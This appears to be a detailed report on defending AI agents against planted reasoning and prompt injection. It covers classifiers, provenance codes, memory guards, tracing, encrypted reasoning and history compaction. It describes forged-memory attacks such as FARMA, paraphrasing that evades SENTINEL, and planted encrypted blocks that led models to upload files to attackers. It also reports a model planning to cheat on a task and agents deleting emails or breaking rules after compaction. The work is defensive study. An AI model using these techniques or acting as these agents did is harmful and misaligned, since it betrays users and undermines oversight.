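A model that mistakes planted text for its own reasoning is unlikely to report it, so other software has to detect the text. That software can inspect text before it reaches the model, check where each entry in the agent's history came from, or trace damage back to the text that caused it. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but often against ordinary injected commands rather than text that imitates an agent's reasoning.

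### Removing thinking tags

The simplest defence is for the harness to delete thinking tags from every message, document and tool result before the model reads it. This requires no log, but the harness should keep the original text, because a thinking tag in a supplier's invoice suggests that someone was trying to deceive the model.

Illendula and colleagues did not build such a filter, but their runs without tags show what a perfect one could achieve. Without tags, attacks that used MiniMax's own reasoning against it succeeded only about a fifth as often. That is a large improvement for a filter that takes little compute, but an attacker who can plant many documents needs only one to work. In the bank-records test, removing tags made no clear difference on one model, and all three models' reasoning still had to be scanned for leaks.

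A perfect filter would also be hard to build. The GLM-5 models no longer mark their reasoning with the tag that earlier GLM models used, but the old tag still affected GLM-5.3-Flash more than it affected either Qwen model. A filter therefore has to cover formats that a developer has abandoned and formats that other companies' models use.

Some attacks need no tags. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 introductions for the same malicious command and ranked them by how strongly the command registered inside the model as a user's message. Introductions that attributed the command to the user, in a plain sentence or a fake chat header, made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%. A filter that deletes fake headers still can't remove every sentence that falsely says who is speaking.

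### Classifiers that look for deliberation

Illendula and colleagues recommend, but have not built, a classifier that flags documents and tool results written in the style of the deployed model's reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), a study of how to extract hidden reasoning from models, suggests but does not test a similar check on the text that models put into tool calls. It warns that legitimate planning tools may produce similar text. Documents could cause the same problem for the classifier, since meeting notes and support tickets often contain someone thinking aloud.

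The closest evidence comes from tests of classifiers that look for ordinary prompt injections. These classifiers need the exact text of each tool result, in the format the agent receives. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and coding questions. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model or an attacker, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again.

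The table shows five of the classifiers. The last three columns give the share of attacks caught when Liu set each classifier's threshold to allow 1% false alarms.

| Classifier | False alarms on AgentDojo at the default threshold | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
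| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

At its default threshold, PIGuard would have stopped about 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. It gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Liu set the 1% thresholds on the same harmless text used in the test, and none of the attacks were adapted to the classifier, so these catch rates are probably higher than an operator would get.

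PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When those instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard detected them no more often than the nine it had not seen. Developers of classifiers for planted reasoning should therefore train them on reasoning embedded in realistic documents and tool results, because isolated samples may not be enough.

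Existing classifiers may also miss planted reasoning because its wording is too calm. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three classifiers on a harmlessly worded instruction hidden in a document, and all three scored it between 0.003 and 0.070 out of 1. A fake note saying that the agent has already checked a file would probably look just as harmless to them.

**Reading activations.** Ye and colleagues asked whether role probes, which use a model's activations to measure whose text a passage resembles, could detect injections. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested a version that measured how strongly outside text registered as system instructions. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts on each of two open-weight models. They reported AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt (0.5 is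 guessing). The probe's AUROC was 0.707 on a Qwen model and 0.770 on a Gemma model. For attacks that succeeded, it was 0.822 and 0.802, respectively.

The ranking of the methods changed when successful attacks were separated from failed ones. PIShield, a detector trained to recognise injected prompts, had the best overall score on Gemma, 0.935. But on Qwen it scored 0.898 on failed attacks and only 0.637 on successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention moves away from the user's task, did best on successful attacks, scoring 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. All these methods require access to the model's internals. Gupta and Tembey did not test a probe for reasoning style.

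**Asking the model.** An operator without that access can ask the model whether it wrote a passage in its history. Wang and colleagues planted text that argued against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When asked, the model identified 9% to 35% of these passages, depending on where they were, and never denied writing unaltered text. With the most effective questions, it identified 95% of planted reasoning.

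This ability was much less reliable on longer transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the coding transcripts it saw as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. Some models' answers also depended on hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident. Since models rely heavily on mismatched style to spot altered text, a copy of a model's own reasoning would probably be the hardest to detect.

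### Checking where a reasoning entry came from

A harness that records where each piece of text came from does not have to rely on style to detect planted reasoning. This is simple during a single run, because the harness receives the model's reasoning directly and can label it. The label is less trustworthy once the history has been stored in a file or shared memory, or passed through another program, where someone could have changed it.

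A *message authentication code* solves this problem. It is a short code computed from a text and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce the right code for a new or altered text. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses such codes to tie users' messages to a session, and *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) adds sequence numbers so that an attacker can't reuse an old request. The same approach could work for reasoning:

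1. When the model replies, the harness records the session number, the entry's position in the history, the time and a hash of the reasoning.
2. It computes a code from these fields with a key that the agent's own commands cannot read, and stores the code with the entry.
3. Before it sends the entry back to the model as earlier reasoning, it recomputes the hash and the code. The check fails if anyone has changed a word, moved the entry or copied it from another session.
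4. It discards an entry that fails, or passes it on labelled as outside text.

aiAuthZ also accepts each message only once and, by default, only within 300 seconds. These rules would not suit reasoning, which a harness sends back to the model at every step, so the entry's session and position matter more.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested authentication codes on records in an agent's memory. The software rejected all 750 bad records, which included forged, altered, expired, reused and unsigned ones. Leong describes this as a test that the software works, since a correct check will always reject a wrong code. It does not estimate how well the system would resist a determined attacker. Separate tests found one flaw, which Leong fixed. The software had accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future.

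A larger limitation is that authentication shows who wrote an entry but not whether the entry is true or its instructions are legitimate. In another of Leong's tests, correctly signed records contained hostile requests to delete files in a folder where the agent had permission to delete them. The agent deleted files in 31 of 42 trials.

The second limit is that a correct label does not determine how the model uses the text. If the supplier's document in the payments example contained fake reasoning, the harness would correctly label it as a tool result, but the model might still treat it as its own thinking. Authentication would only stop the fake reasoning from entering the stored history as the agent's own.

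Even that protection fails if the agent rewrites the text. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an agent that reads hostile material, summarises it and saves the summary under its own valid signature. The compaction summary in the payments example, "older June file obsolete, remove", would also pass a signature check.

MemLineage records which earlier texts influenced each new memory entry, and blocks sensitive actions that rest on an entry with an untrusted source. In a simulation with three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one kind and MemLineage stopped all three. Its weak point is measuring influence. In one simulation, the measured influence fell by 30% with each rewrite, so a threshold that caught hostile text after one rewrite could miss it after five.

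### SENTINEL and forged memories

An attacker who can write to an agent's long-term memory can plant reasoning there. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, called FARMA. In one test, an agent had to validate patients' data before importing it into a medical database. The attacker wrote in the agent's memory that an earlier system had already validated the data, then added notes that cited the earlier entries as established practice. None of the entries contained instructions, but the agent skipped the check because its memory listed the validation as done.

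The same researchers built a defence called SENTINEL. It needs each entry's text, type and stated source, plus a count of the entries already in memory, but it does not need the agent's current chain of thought. It has five layers:

| Layer | What it checks | Result for a FARMA note |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keywords | Words such as "skip" and "bypass" | Passes, because the wording is neutral |
| 2. Source label | Assigns a distrust score: 0 for the agent or system, 0.4 for tools and other outside sources, 1 for unknown sources | Gets 0, because the note names the agent as its source |
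| 3. Threshold | Whether the distrust score is too high | Passes |
| 4. Patterns | More suspicious phrases, and a risk score based on the distrust score | Passes |
| 5. Reasoning Guard | Signs that the note is a forged record of reasoning | Fails |

The second layer fails because it relies on fields that the attacker fills in. FARMA sets the source to "AGENT" and the trust label to "VERIFIED", and SENTINEL has no independent record to check these against.

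The Reasoning Guard checks for five signals: reasoning-like text from an outside source, claims of more past runs than the memory contains, many stock phrases such as "established pattern", claims of perfect success over many runs, and standard opening phrases. Each signal contributes up to 0.2 to a note's score, and SENTINEL rejects notes that score above 0.5, so rejection requires at least three signals.

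Without a defence, the FARMA attack succeeded in all 50 trials of the medical task on each of three models. With SENTINEL, it never succeeded, although 50 trials cannot rule out a success rate of up to about 7%. SENTINEL also reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 6% on a question-answering task and from 48% to 0% on a shopping task. On the medical task, removing SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard layer returned the attack's success rate to 100%, while removing any other layer made no difference.

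SENTINEL raised no false alarms on 326 genuine notes, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. But Karamchandani and colleagues took its list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's templates, so the test was easy. They report that SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and paraphrased the notes.

Rahman and Kim (2026) confirmed this in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* by reproducing the guard themselves. Reworded notes succeeded in 295 of 300 trials on GPT-4o with no defence and in all 300 with SENTINEL. When they gave a language model the list of signals and asked it to write notes that avoided them, some of its first batch worked. The only claim in one of them was that a source had "been processed previously". A filter that blocked such a plain sentence would also block many genuine notes.

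Rahman and Kim also found that SENTINEL wrongly blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate operations. Some of their genuine notes were worded like audit logs, which may explain why their result was so much worse than the original. Operators whose agents write formal logs should expect more false alarms than in the original test.

One proposed method checks what a note in the agent's memory claims instead of how the note is written. The software that carries out the agent's actions keeps a protected log of every safety step it performs. When the agent wants to skip a step because its memory says the step is done, the software looks for a matching entry in the log and performs the step if there is none. In tests, this stopped every forged note and never blocked a skip that the log supported. Even a compromised plug-in with permission to write signed memories can't make a step appear in the log without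 performing it.

*PCM* (2026) applies a similar idea to messages between agents. A service that the agents cannot control records their tool calls, and each message includes the records that support its claims.

This protects only the steps the operator has listed in advance. In the payments example, a rule requiring approval before any deletion would defeat a fake note saying the employee had approved it. Without such a rule, the log would never be checked.

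### Tracing an injection after the event

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, describe a system for investigators who already know that something went wrong. It needs the user's requests, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. It also assumes that the attacker could not alter the log. It works as follows:

1. The investigator names a suspicious action, such as the deletion of a file. AgentTracer finds the matching tool call and the user request that preceded it.
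2. A language model reads the reasoning before each tool call and extracts the information the agent relied on, what it intended to do and the result it expected. AgentTracer uses this to link the calls that belong to the same goal.
3. AgentTracer works out which actions, targets and conditions the user's request allows, including necessary steps that the user did not mention. It marks every call that goes beyond them.
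4. It follows the marked calls backwards from the suspicious action. If they lead to outside content, it names that content as the source. If they don't, it does not blame an injection.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with the records of 1,800 normal requests. In 94.17% of cases, it found the exact point where the injection entered. Of the tool calls it attributed to an attack, 93.56% were part of that attack. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it located 94%, while the best of seven other methods located 76%.

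On 100 logs without attacks, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links between tool calls (3.52%). Yao and colleagues did not measure how often it would blame an innocent document. That is a separate rate, because AgentTracer names a source only when the marked calls lead back to one.

Without the reasoning, AgentTracer can use only the tool records. To estimate the effect, Yao and colleagues linked the tool calls in time order instead of by the reasoning behind them. AgentTracer's accuracy in finding the injection fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of the attack's steps it recovered fell from 90% to 59%. This is good evidence that the links found in the reasoning help an investigation, but Yao and colleagues did not rerun the whole system on logs with the reasoning deleted.

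The attacks in these tests were natural-language instructions, and planted reasoning could be harder to trace. AgentTracer relies on the agent's reasoning to identify which document influenced a decision, but an agent that has mistaken a fake note for its own thinking may never mention the document the note came from. In the payments example, AgentTracer would probably mark the deletion, because the employee had asked only for an explanation. But the agent's reasoning cited the compaction summary, so AgentTracer might trace the deletion only to that summary and not to the supplier's document.

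### Combining signals when attacks are rare

Suppose 100 of every million documents an agent reads contain planted reasoning, and a style classifier flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. For every million documents, it would catch 95 of the 100 and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

That classifier is better than most of those Liu tested. At the same false alarm rate, PIGuard would catch about two of the 100, based on its result on AgentDojo.

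Suppose a second check looks for tool calls that go beyond the user's request. It flags 90% of the runs with planted reasoning and 1% of the others, and its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. For simplicity, each run reads one document.

| When the system raises an alarm | Planted documents caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags the document | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
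| Either check flags the run | 99 or 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Both checks flag the run | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

Requiring both signals reduces the alarms to a manageable number but misses about nine more attacks. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check were another style classifier, both might wrongly flag the same meeting notes. If it wrongly flagged half of the first classifier's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain and fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

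An operator should therefore combine checks that use different evidence, such as the style of a document, the recorded source of a claim and the action that follows. A flag from a style classifier is too weak a reason to block a document, but it could trigger stricter rules in the harness for the rest of the run. The agent could still read the supplier's document and finish its explanation, but would need the employee's approval before deleting anything.

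## Reasoning that providers summarise, encrypt or delete

Many of the checks in the previous section need reasoning that a company can read. Companies that build agents on closed models often get almost none, because the provider returns a summary, encrypted text or an empty field instead.

### What customers receive

When a Claude model reasons before it answers, its response includes a *thinking block*. According to *Thinking*, an Anthropic guide for developers, the block has a text field for readable text and a signature field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The readable text is a summary that a different model writes, and no setting returns the original. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the text field stays empty unless the developer asks for the summary.

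Customers may not notice this until they need the text. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening a Claude Code session log to inspect the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature instead of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. The Claude 4 models were the first to return summaries instead.

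If a reasoning block has an empty text field, the model reasoned and Anthropic withheld the words. If the block is missing, the model may have skipped reasoning because the request was simple. A log should therefore record whether the block was empty or missing.

OpenAI's equivalent is a *reasoning item*. According to the technical definition quoted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the item has an identifier, a summary and a field for encrypted content, which OpenAI fills only if the developer requests it. The summary can be empty even after a lot of reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, researchers tried three prompts on an OpenAI model and got no summary in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although OpenAI billed them for roughly 1,700 to 3,500 tokens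 of reasoning per case.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues examined all three companies' interfaces in July 2026 and found that Google's Gemini models also return encrypted reasoning (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026).

All three companies report how many reasoning tokens the model used. This count is often the customer's only direct measurement of the original text. If a two-line summary replaces 4,000 tokens, the customer knows that most of the reasoning is missing but cannot tell what it contained.

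Developers can't reliably get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such a request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Developers who want an agent to record its reasons, as the Agent Execution Record does, should ask for a short statement of purpose rather than the chain of thought.

### Why customers store blocks they cannot read

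The history that a harness resends with each call is more useful if it includes the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that access to previous reasoning items improves a model's performance and lowers costs.

The customer stores the encrypted reasoning because keeping it on the provider's servers would take storage, and some customers cannot let a provider keep their data. An authentication code reveals any change to the encrypted reasoning. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says that Anthropic's signature also lets the server verify that Claude generated the reasoning.

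### Reasons for hiding the text

Providers hide reasoning partly because rivals can train their own models on it. Releasing only summaries does not fully prevent this. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a model trained to reconstruct detailed reasoning from another model's answers and summaries. Panfilov and colleagues cite one result, in which a small Qwen model scored 76.0% on a maths test after training on the reconstructions and 68.4% after training on answers alone. The result also supports the providers' concern, because the real reasoning would probably help a rival's model at least as much as the reconstructions did.

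Providers also hide reasoning because it can contain hazardous content. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal but to tell them only what carmakers should improve. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning went through the weaknesses that thieves exploit. This was a single demonstration, but the problem is hard to avoid, because training the model not to think about such things would put pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's coding experiment showed that such pressure can remove the evidence that monitors need. Developers who hide the reasoning don't have to train against it.

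The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of the industry. It does not recommend that developers publish chains of thought, because public attention would pressure them to "sanitize" the text. That is a good reason not to publish reasoning, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a vetted auditor. Whether to show it to ordinary customers is a harder question, because customers can include rivals and criminals.

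The third reason is privacy. An agent's reasoning repeats material from the files and messages it has read, and an application that displayed it might show one person's data to another. Encryption reduces that risk, but it prevents the customer from finding and removing private data in the reasoning.

### What a summary leaves out or adds

Li and colleagues warned that summaries can distort reasoning but did not test this. Panfilov and colleagues found examples. They recovered the hidden reasoning behind 33 answers to problems from AIME 2025, an American maths competition, and compared it with the summaries. Eighteen answers came from Claude Opus 4.8 and fifteen from GPT-5.6 Sol.

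| The reasoning | The summary | What a reader of the summary would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opened with a remembered answer, then wavered between other remembered values before calculating | Opened with an orderly calculation | The model already had an answer in mind and was unsure of it |
| Half-remembered a value, with a question mark, and abandoned it | Stated the value as a fact, then gave a different result two sentences later | The first value was a guess |
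| "Let me verify by computing" | "Let me set up coordinates" | The calculation was a check on an answer the model already had |
| Counted the possible pairings of twelve letters, then considered how to format the reply | Covered only the formatting | The entire mathematical argument |

In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. By the researchers' count, the summary disclosed this in 8 of the 9, but a monitor cannot tell which summaries fail to disclose it. If an agent decided to delete a file and then looked for reasons, a summary like the third one could make it appear that the reasons led to the decision.

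A fluent summary can also hide that the reasoning was barely readable. Panfilov and colleagues found compressed and repetitive language throughout the reasoning of GPT models. A customer who sees only summaries would not notice if a new model's reasoning became harder to follow.

These 33 cases cannot show how often summaries mislead, because the researchers inspected pairs that a language model had first picked out as suspicious. They also could not confirm that the recovered text was exact, although its length closely matched the provider's token count. None of the problems gave the model a reason to misbehave.

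There is even less direct evidence about monitors. Yeadon and colleagues describe an experiment from *How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?* (Algaba and others, 2026), in which readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. The benefit of summaries and traces depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether it could see the original question. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people reasoning problems along with a model's answer, its full trace or a summary. People who saw summaries did about as well as those who saw only answers. Both studies concern the correctness of answers, and a summary that is good enough for judging an answer might still omit a plan to deceive the user.

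METR's test of hidden side tasks came closer, but its monitors read original reasoning from one agent and summaries from another. None of these studies tested the same monitor on both the raw reasoning and the provider's summary of the same misbehaving runs. For closed models, the providers are best placed to make this comparison because they have both texts. Outside researchers could approximate it by having a second model summarise an open-weight model's traces. Until someone makes the comparison, operators should not assume that detection rates from studies of raw reasoning apply to monitors that read summaries.

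### Private data in published sessions

Developers sometimes publish whole agent sessions so that others can reproduce or study their work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the text of 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks in them. They found at least one real private item in 1,028 of the blocks (0.3%), spread over 328 sessions (4.9%).

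They then set aside sessions from benchmarks, which often use invented people, and counted each distinct item once:

| Type of item | Found in the hidden reasoning | Absent from the visible chat |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and other personal information | 204 | 13 |
| Passwords, keys and access tokens | 126 | 16 |
| File paths, web addresses, account numbers and other items | 374 | 35 |
| **Total** | **704** | **64** |

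More than half of the items are in the last row, and many of those are file paths that would do little harm by themselves. The second row is more serious because it includes 62 keys for online services, 11 of which appeared only in the reasoning.

Most likely, either the model brought in the 64 hidden items from its stored memory or the user deleted them from the visible text before publishing the session. Asking an agent to remove private data from a session can make the problem worse, because the agent's reasoning may list every value it has to remove. The encrypted block then contains the private data even though the visible text is clean.

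The counts are approximate. One language model flagged 27,165 blocks, and a second check covered 6,950 of them, so the researchers may have missed some items. The second check also counted doubtful values as real, which would raise the totals. The sample contains only sessions that people chose to publish. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to hold more sensitive data, which is plausible but untested.

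The researchers also searched the recovered text for the word "cheat" and found several cases in which a model appeared to consider cheating. In one, a user had asked GPT-5.2 for a quantum algorithm to factor 15. The model wrote that it "could cheat by returning 3 and 5 regardless", and it planned to fall back on those numbers if its calculation failed. The researchers give no rate for such cases and warn that unreadable reasoning makes them hard to find. Monitors are meant to detect sentences like this one, but the customer had stored it in a form that their monitors could not read.

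### A planted block with nothing to read

An encrypted reasoning block can also carry a prompt injection. Panfilov and colleagues produced a block in which a model had accepted an attacker's instruction as its own idea. They then placed the block in another conversation, where a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The model's script also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. In a second demonstration, they planted a block near the end of a long research session. When someone resumed the session with Claude Opus 4.7, the model sent a file of research notes to an outside server every time it updated the file.

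The detection methods in the previous section would not have found either block, because a filter would have had no tags to remove and a classifier no style to examine. The authentication code was valid because one of the provider's own models had written the text, but as with the signed records in Leong's tests, a valid code did not make the instruction legitimate.

The upload was in the script, so a monitor that read the code or watched network connections could have caught it. An investigator would then have had trouble working out why the agent did it, because nothing in the readable history mentioned an upload. The researchers report these as demonstrations and give no success rates.

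A harness can reduce this risk without reading the block. It can track which blocks it received from the model during its own runs and discard any that arrived with somebody else's session. The agent would lose some of the earlier reasoning and might have to repeat work.

### Proposed fixes

Panfilov and colleagues reported the problem to the providers before publishing, and could not repeat the attacks afterwards. At least one route stayed open longer. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a cloud company reselling the models had still not fixed its service in September. The researchers who found this had told the companies concerned.

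The weakness was that the authentication code covered only a block's content, so nothing tied the block to the person or conversation it came from. Panfilov and colleagues propose several remedies.

**The provider could store the reasoning** and give the customer only a random identifier, which the provider would use to look up the text. This would leave no reasoning block for the customer to leak or an attacker to plant. The provider would need more storage and a more complicated system, and customers who forbid the provider to keep their data could not use this option.

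The provider could **tie each block to a user** by including the user's identity in the authenticated part of the block and rejecting the block if a different user sends it. This takes little compute and requires no stored history. It would have stopped the planted blocks from working in another user's account.

**Tie each block to its place in a session.** Each new block would carry a hash computed from the user, the session and the block before it:

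hₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here rₙ is the reasoning in block n, H is the hash function, ‖ joins items together, and the salts are extra values mixed into the hash. If someone moved a block to another conversation, its hash would no longer match. Strict chaining would cause problems when a harness compacts a long history or a user branches off a conversation, because both remove or rearrange blocks. The researchers therefore suggest enforcing the order of the remaining blocks but allowing some to be missing. An attacker who has a complete session could still replay it from the start.

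None of this protects blocks that are already public. For those, the researchers recommend that providers retire the old keys, so that no one can decode the blocks again. Retiring the keys would also make the reasoning in every customer's archive unreadable, so they suggest letting businesses have old sessions re-signed first. A company that stores encrypted blocks in case of a future investigation is relying on the provider to keep a key that the provider may have good security reasons to destroy.

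The fixes would stop outsiders from reading the reasoning a model produces for a customer, but the customer still couldn't read it. Panfilov and colleagues think that, on safety grounds alone, users should see the unredacted text. They suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models, which rivals have less to gain from copying.

### Zero-retention contracts

Some customers require the provider to keep nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that, after processing a request, the company retains none of an eligible customer's prompts or responses except images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI's guide to data controls says that the arrangement also keeps the content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs and overrides any request to store a response.

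When the reasoning is also encrypted, the customer holds the only lasting copy but OpenAI holds the key, so neither can investigate the reasoning alone. Customers can choose to share information with OpenAI to support an investigation, but OpenAI does not offer in the announcement to decrypt their reasoning.

Zero retention also makes it harder to detect misuse as it happens. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, but some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. A user might disguise an attack as a series of routine questions, or an agent might keep working after someone told it to stop. OpenAI says that in some other recent deployments of leading models, providers have dealt with this by requiring customers to let them keep sensitive content.

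Private Safety Processing, a system that OpenAI was testing with early customers in August 2026, could restore some of the monitoring that zero retention removes. Automated checks examine related interactions together. The content stays on the customer's own machines or, in an option still in development, on OpenAI's servers under keys that the customer controls. If the checks find a problem, OpenAI staff receive its category and severity but none of the text. OpenAI's announcement gives no detection or false alarm rates. A customer disputing a false alarm would have to decide whether to reveal the protected content.

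A provider could go further and delete the reasoning after every turn without returning it. Panfilov and colleagues note that some Qwen models have a setting for this. Deletion mostly removes the privacy problem because there is no block to steal or plant, but nobody can read the reasoning later, and the agent has to continue without its earlier thoughts.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The agent in the payments example would probably not qualify. Three articles matter here:

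- **Article 12** requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- **Article 19** requires the system's provider to keep these logs, so far as they are under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months.
- **Article 26** puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system.

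Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

The original Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check which dates are in force before planning around them.

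The articles do not mention reasoning. Article 12 refers to "events" and lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These include when someone used the system and which input produced a match. On a plain reading, a log of tool calls and their times could satisfy the Act without including any of the agent's reasoning. A regulator could argue that some risks are impossible to identify without that reasoning, but the text does not require that conclusion.

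Even if "events" did include reasoning, the duty might fall on a company that cannot read the reasoning. The Act's "provider" is whoever puts the high-risk system on the market under its own name, which could be a recruitment firm whose agent runs on another company's model. The firm controls the encrypted block as a file but not the text inside. It might keep the block for six months, comply with the rule and still be unable to explain why an application was rejected.

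### Keeping enough to investigate

Stored reasoning can be the only readable evidence of why an agent acted, but it can also contain passwords and personal details. How long to keep it depends on how quickly the company is likely to notice a problem. The auditor in the payments example came back after a week, so keeping the full trace for 30 days would have been enough. Thirty days could be too short for an attack that plants text gradually over several months.

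About one published session in twenty contained something private, so keeping all reasoning for years would be hard to justify. A company could instead keep tool calls and delegation records for a long time, keep full reasoning for a few weeks, and extend that period for any run that a monitor flags or a person questions. It would still lose the reasoning behind any incident that nobody noticed before that reasoning was deleted.

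A company can reduce some of the privacy risk without deleting evidence. If it regularly replaces the passwords and keys that its agents handle, the old ones in its logs become useless to a thief. Names and addresses still need access controls. Software can also search readable reasoning for secrets before it is stored. Encrypted blocks can't be searched this way, so a company should protect them as if they contained everything the agent had read. It should also remove them before sharing any session that involved private data, as Panfilov and colleagues advise.

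The providers could make this choice easier by decrypting a customer's own blocks when the customer is investigating an incident. They could verify who owns the session, release only the reasoning from that run and record the request. Rivals would gain little from such occasional releases, and the customer could finally use the evidence it has been storing.

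## What is lost when an agent compresses its own history

An agent can lose readable history when it compacts that history, even if nobody encrypts or deletes it. The agent then continues from a shorter version that usually keeps the task but may omit the rules for doing it or the reasons for earlier decisions.

### How compaction works

A typical compaction has four steps:

1. **Trigger.** The harness or the provider's server counts the tokens in the history and acts when they reach a threshold. Most harnesses set this at 90% to 95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Developers can also request a compaction themselves.
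2. **Summary.** A model reads the history and writes a summary of the work so far. This is usually the model that is doing the task, but some harnesses let the developer choose a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude writes the summary on the company's server.
3. **Replacement.** The summary takes the place of the older messages. Some harnesses keep the user's original request or the last few messages word for word. Others replace everything except the system instructions.
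4. **Continuation.** The model's next input contains the system instructions, the summary and any messages the harness kept. The agent carries on from there.

Some harnesses skip the summary and delete old tool results, old reasoning or the oldest messages by a fixed rule.

### A full copy helps the investigator but not the agent

Compaction can remove a rule or fact that an agent still needs, and it can leave an investigator without a record of why the agent acted. Keeping an untouched copy of the full history solves only the second problem.

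Many harnesses keep a copy of the full transcript, and Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* shows how a developer can save one just before each compaction.

But the agent still works from the summary. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. Task scores were no better than with the summary alone, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not test whether the file helped agents follow their rules, but if nothing in the summary shows that a rule was dropped, the agent has little reason to search the file for it.

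With OpenAI's built-in compaction, the server returns an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable". A customer can save the history from before the compaction but cannot read the condensed version that the agent used afterwards, so a monitor cannot check whether a rule survived the compaction.

### Rules that disappear

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway (Fortune, 2026). In a post quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Yue wrote that her large inbox had triggered compaction, and that the agent "lost my original instruction".

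Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally with an open-weight model in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction. After compaction, it deleted some without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect more broadly with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. In each session, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then works through a series of harmless tasks, and finally gets a request that the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's last tool call has the forbidden effect. Chen ran nine tasks three times on each of seven models:

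| Condition | Sessions in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule present in the full history | 0% |
| History compacted | 30% |
| No rule given | 47% |

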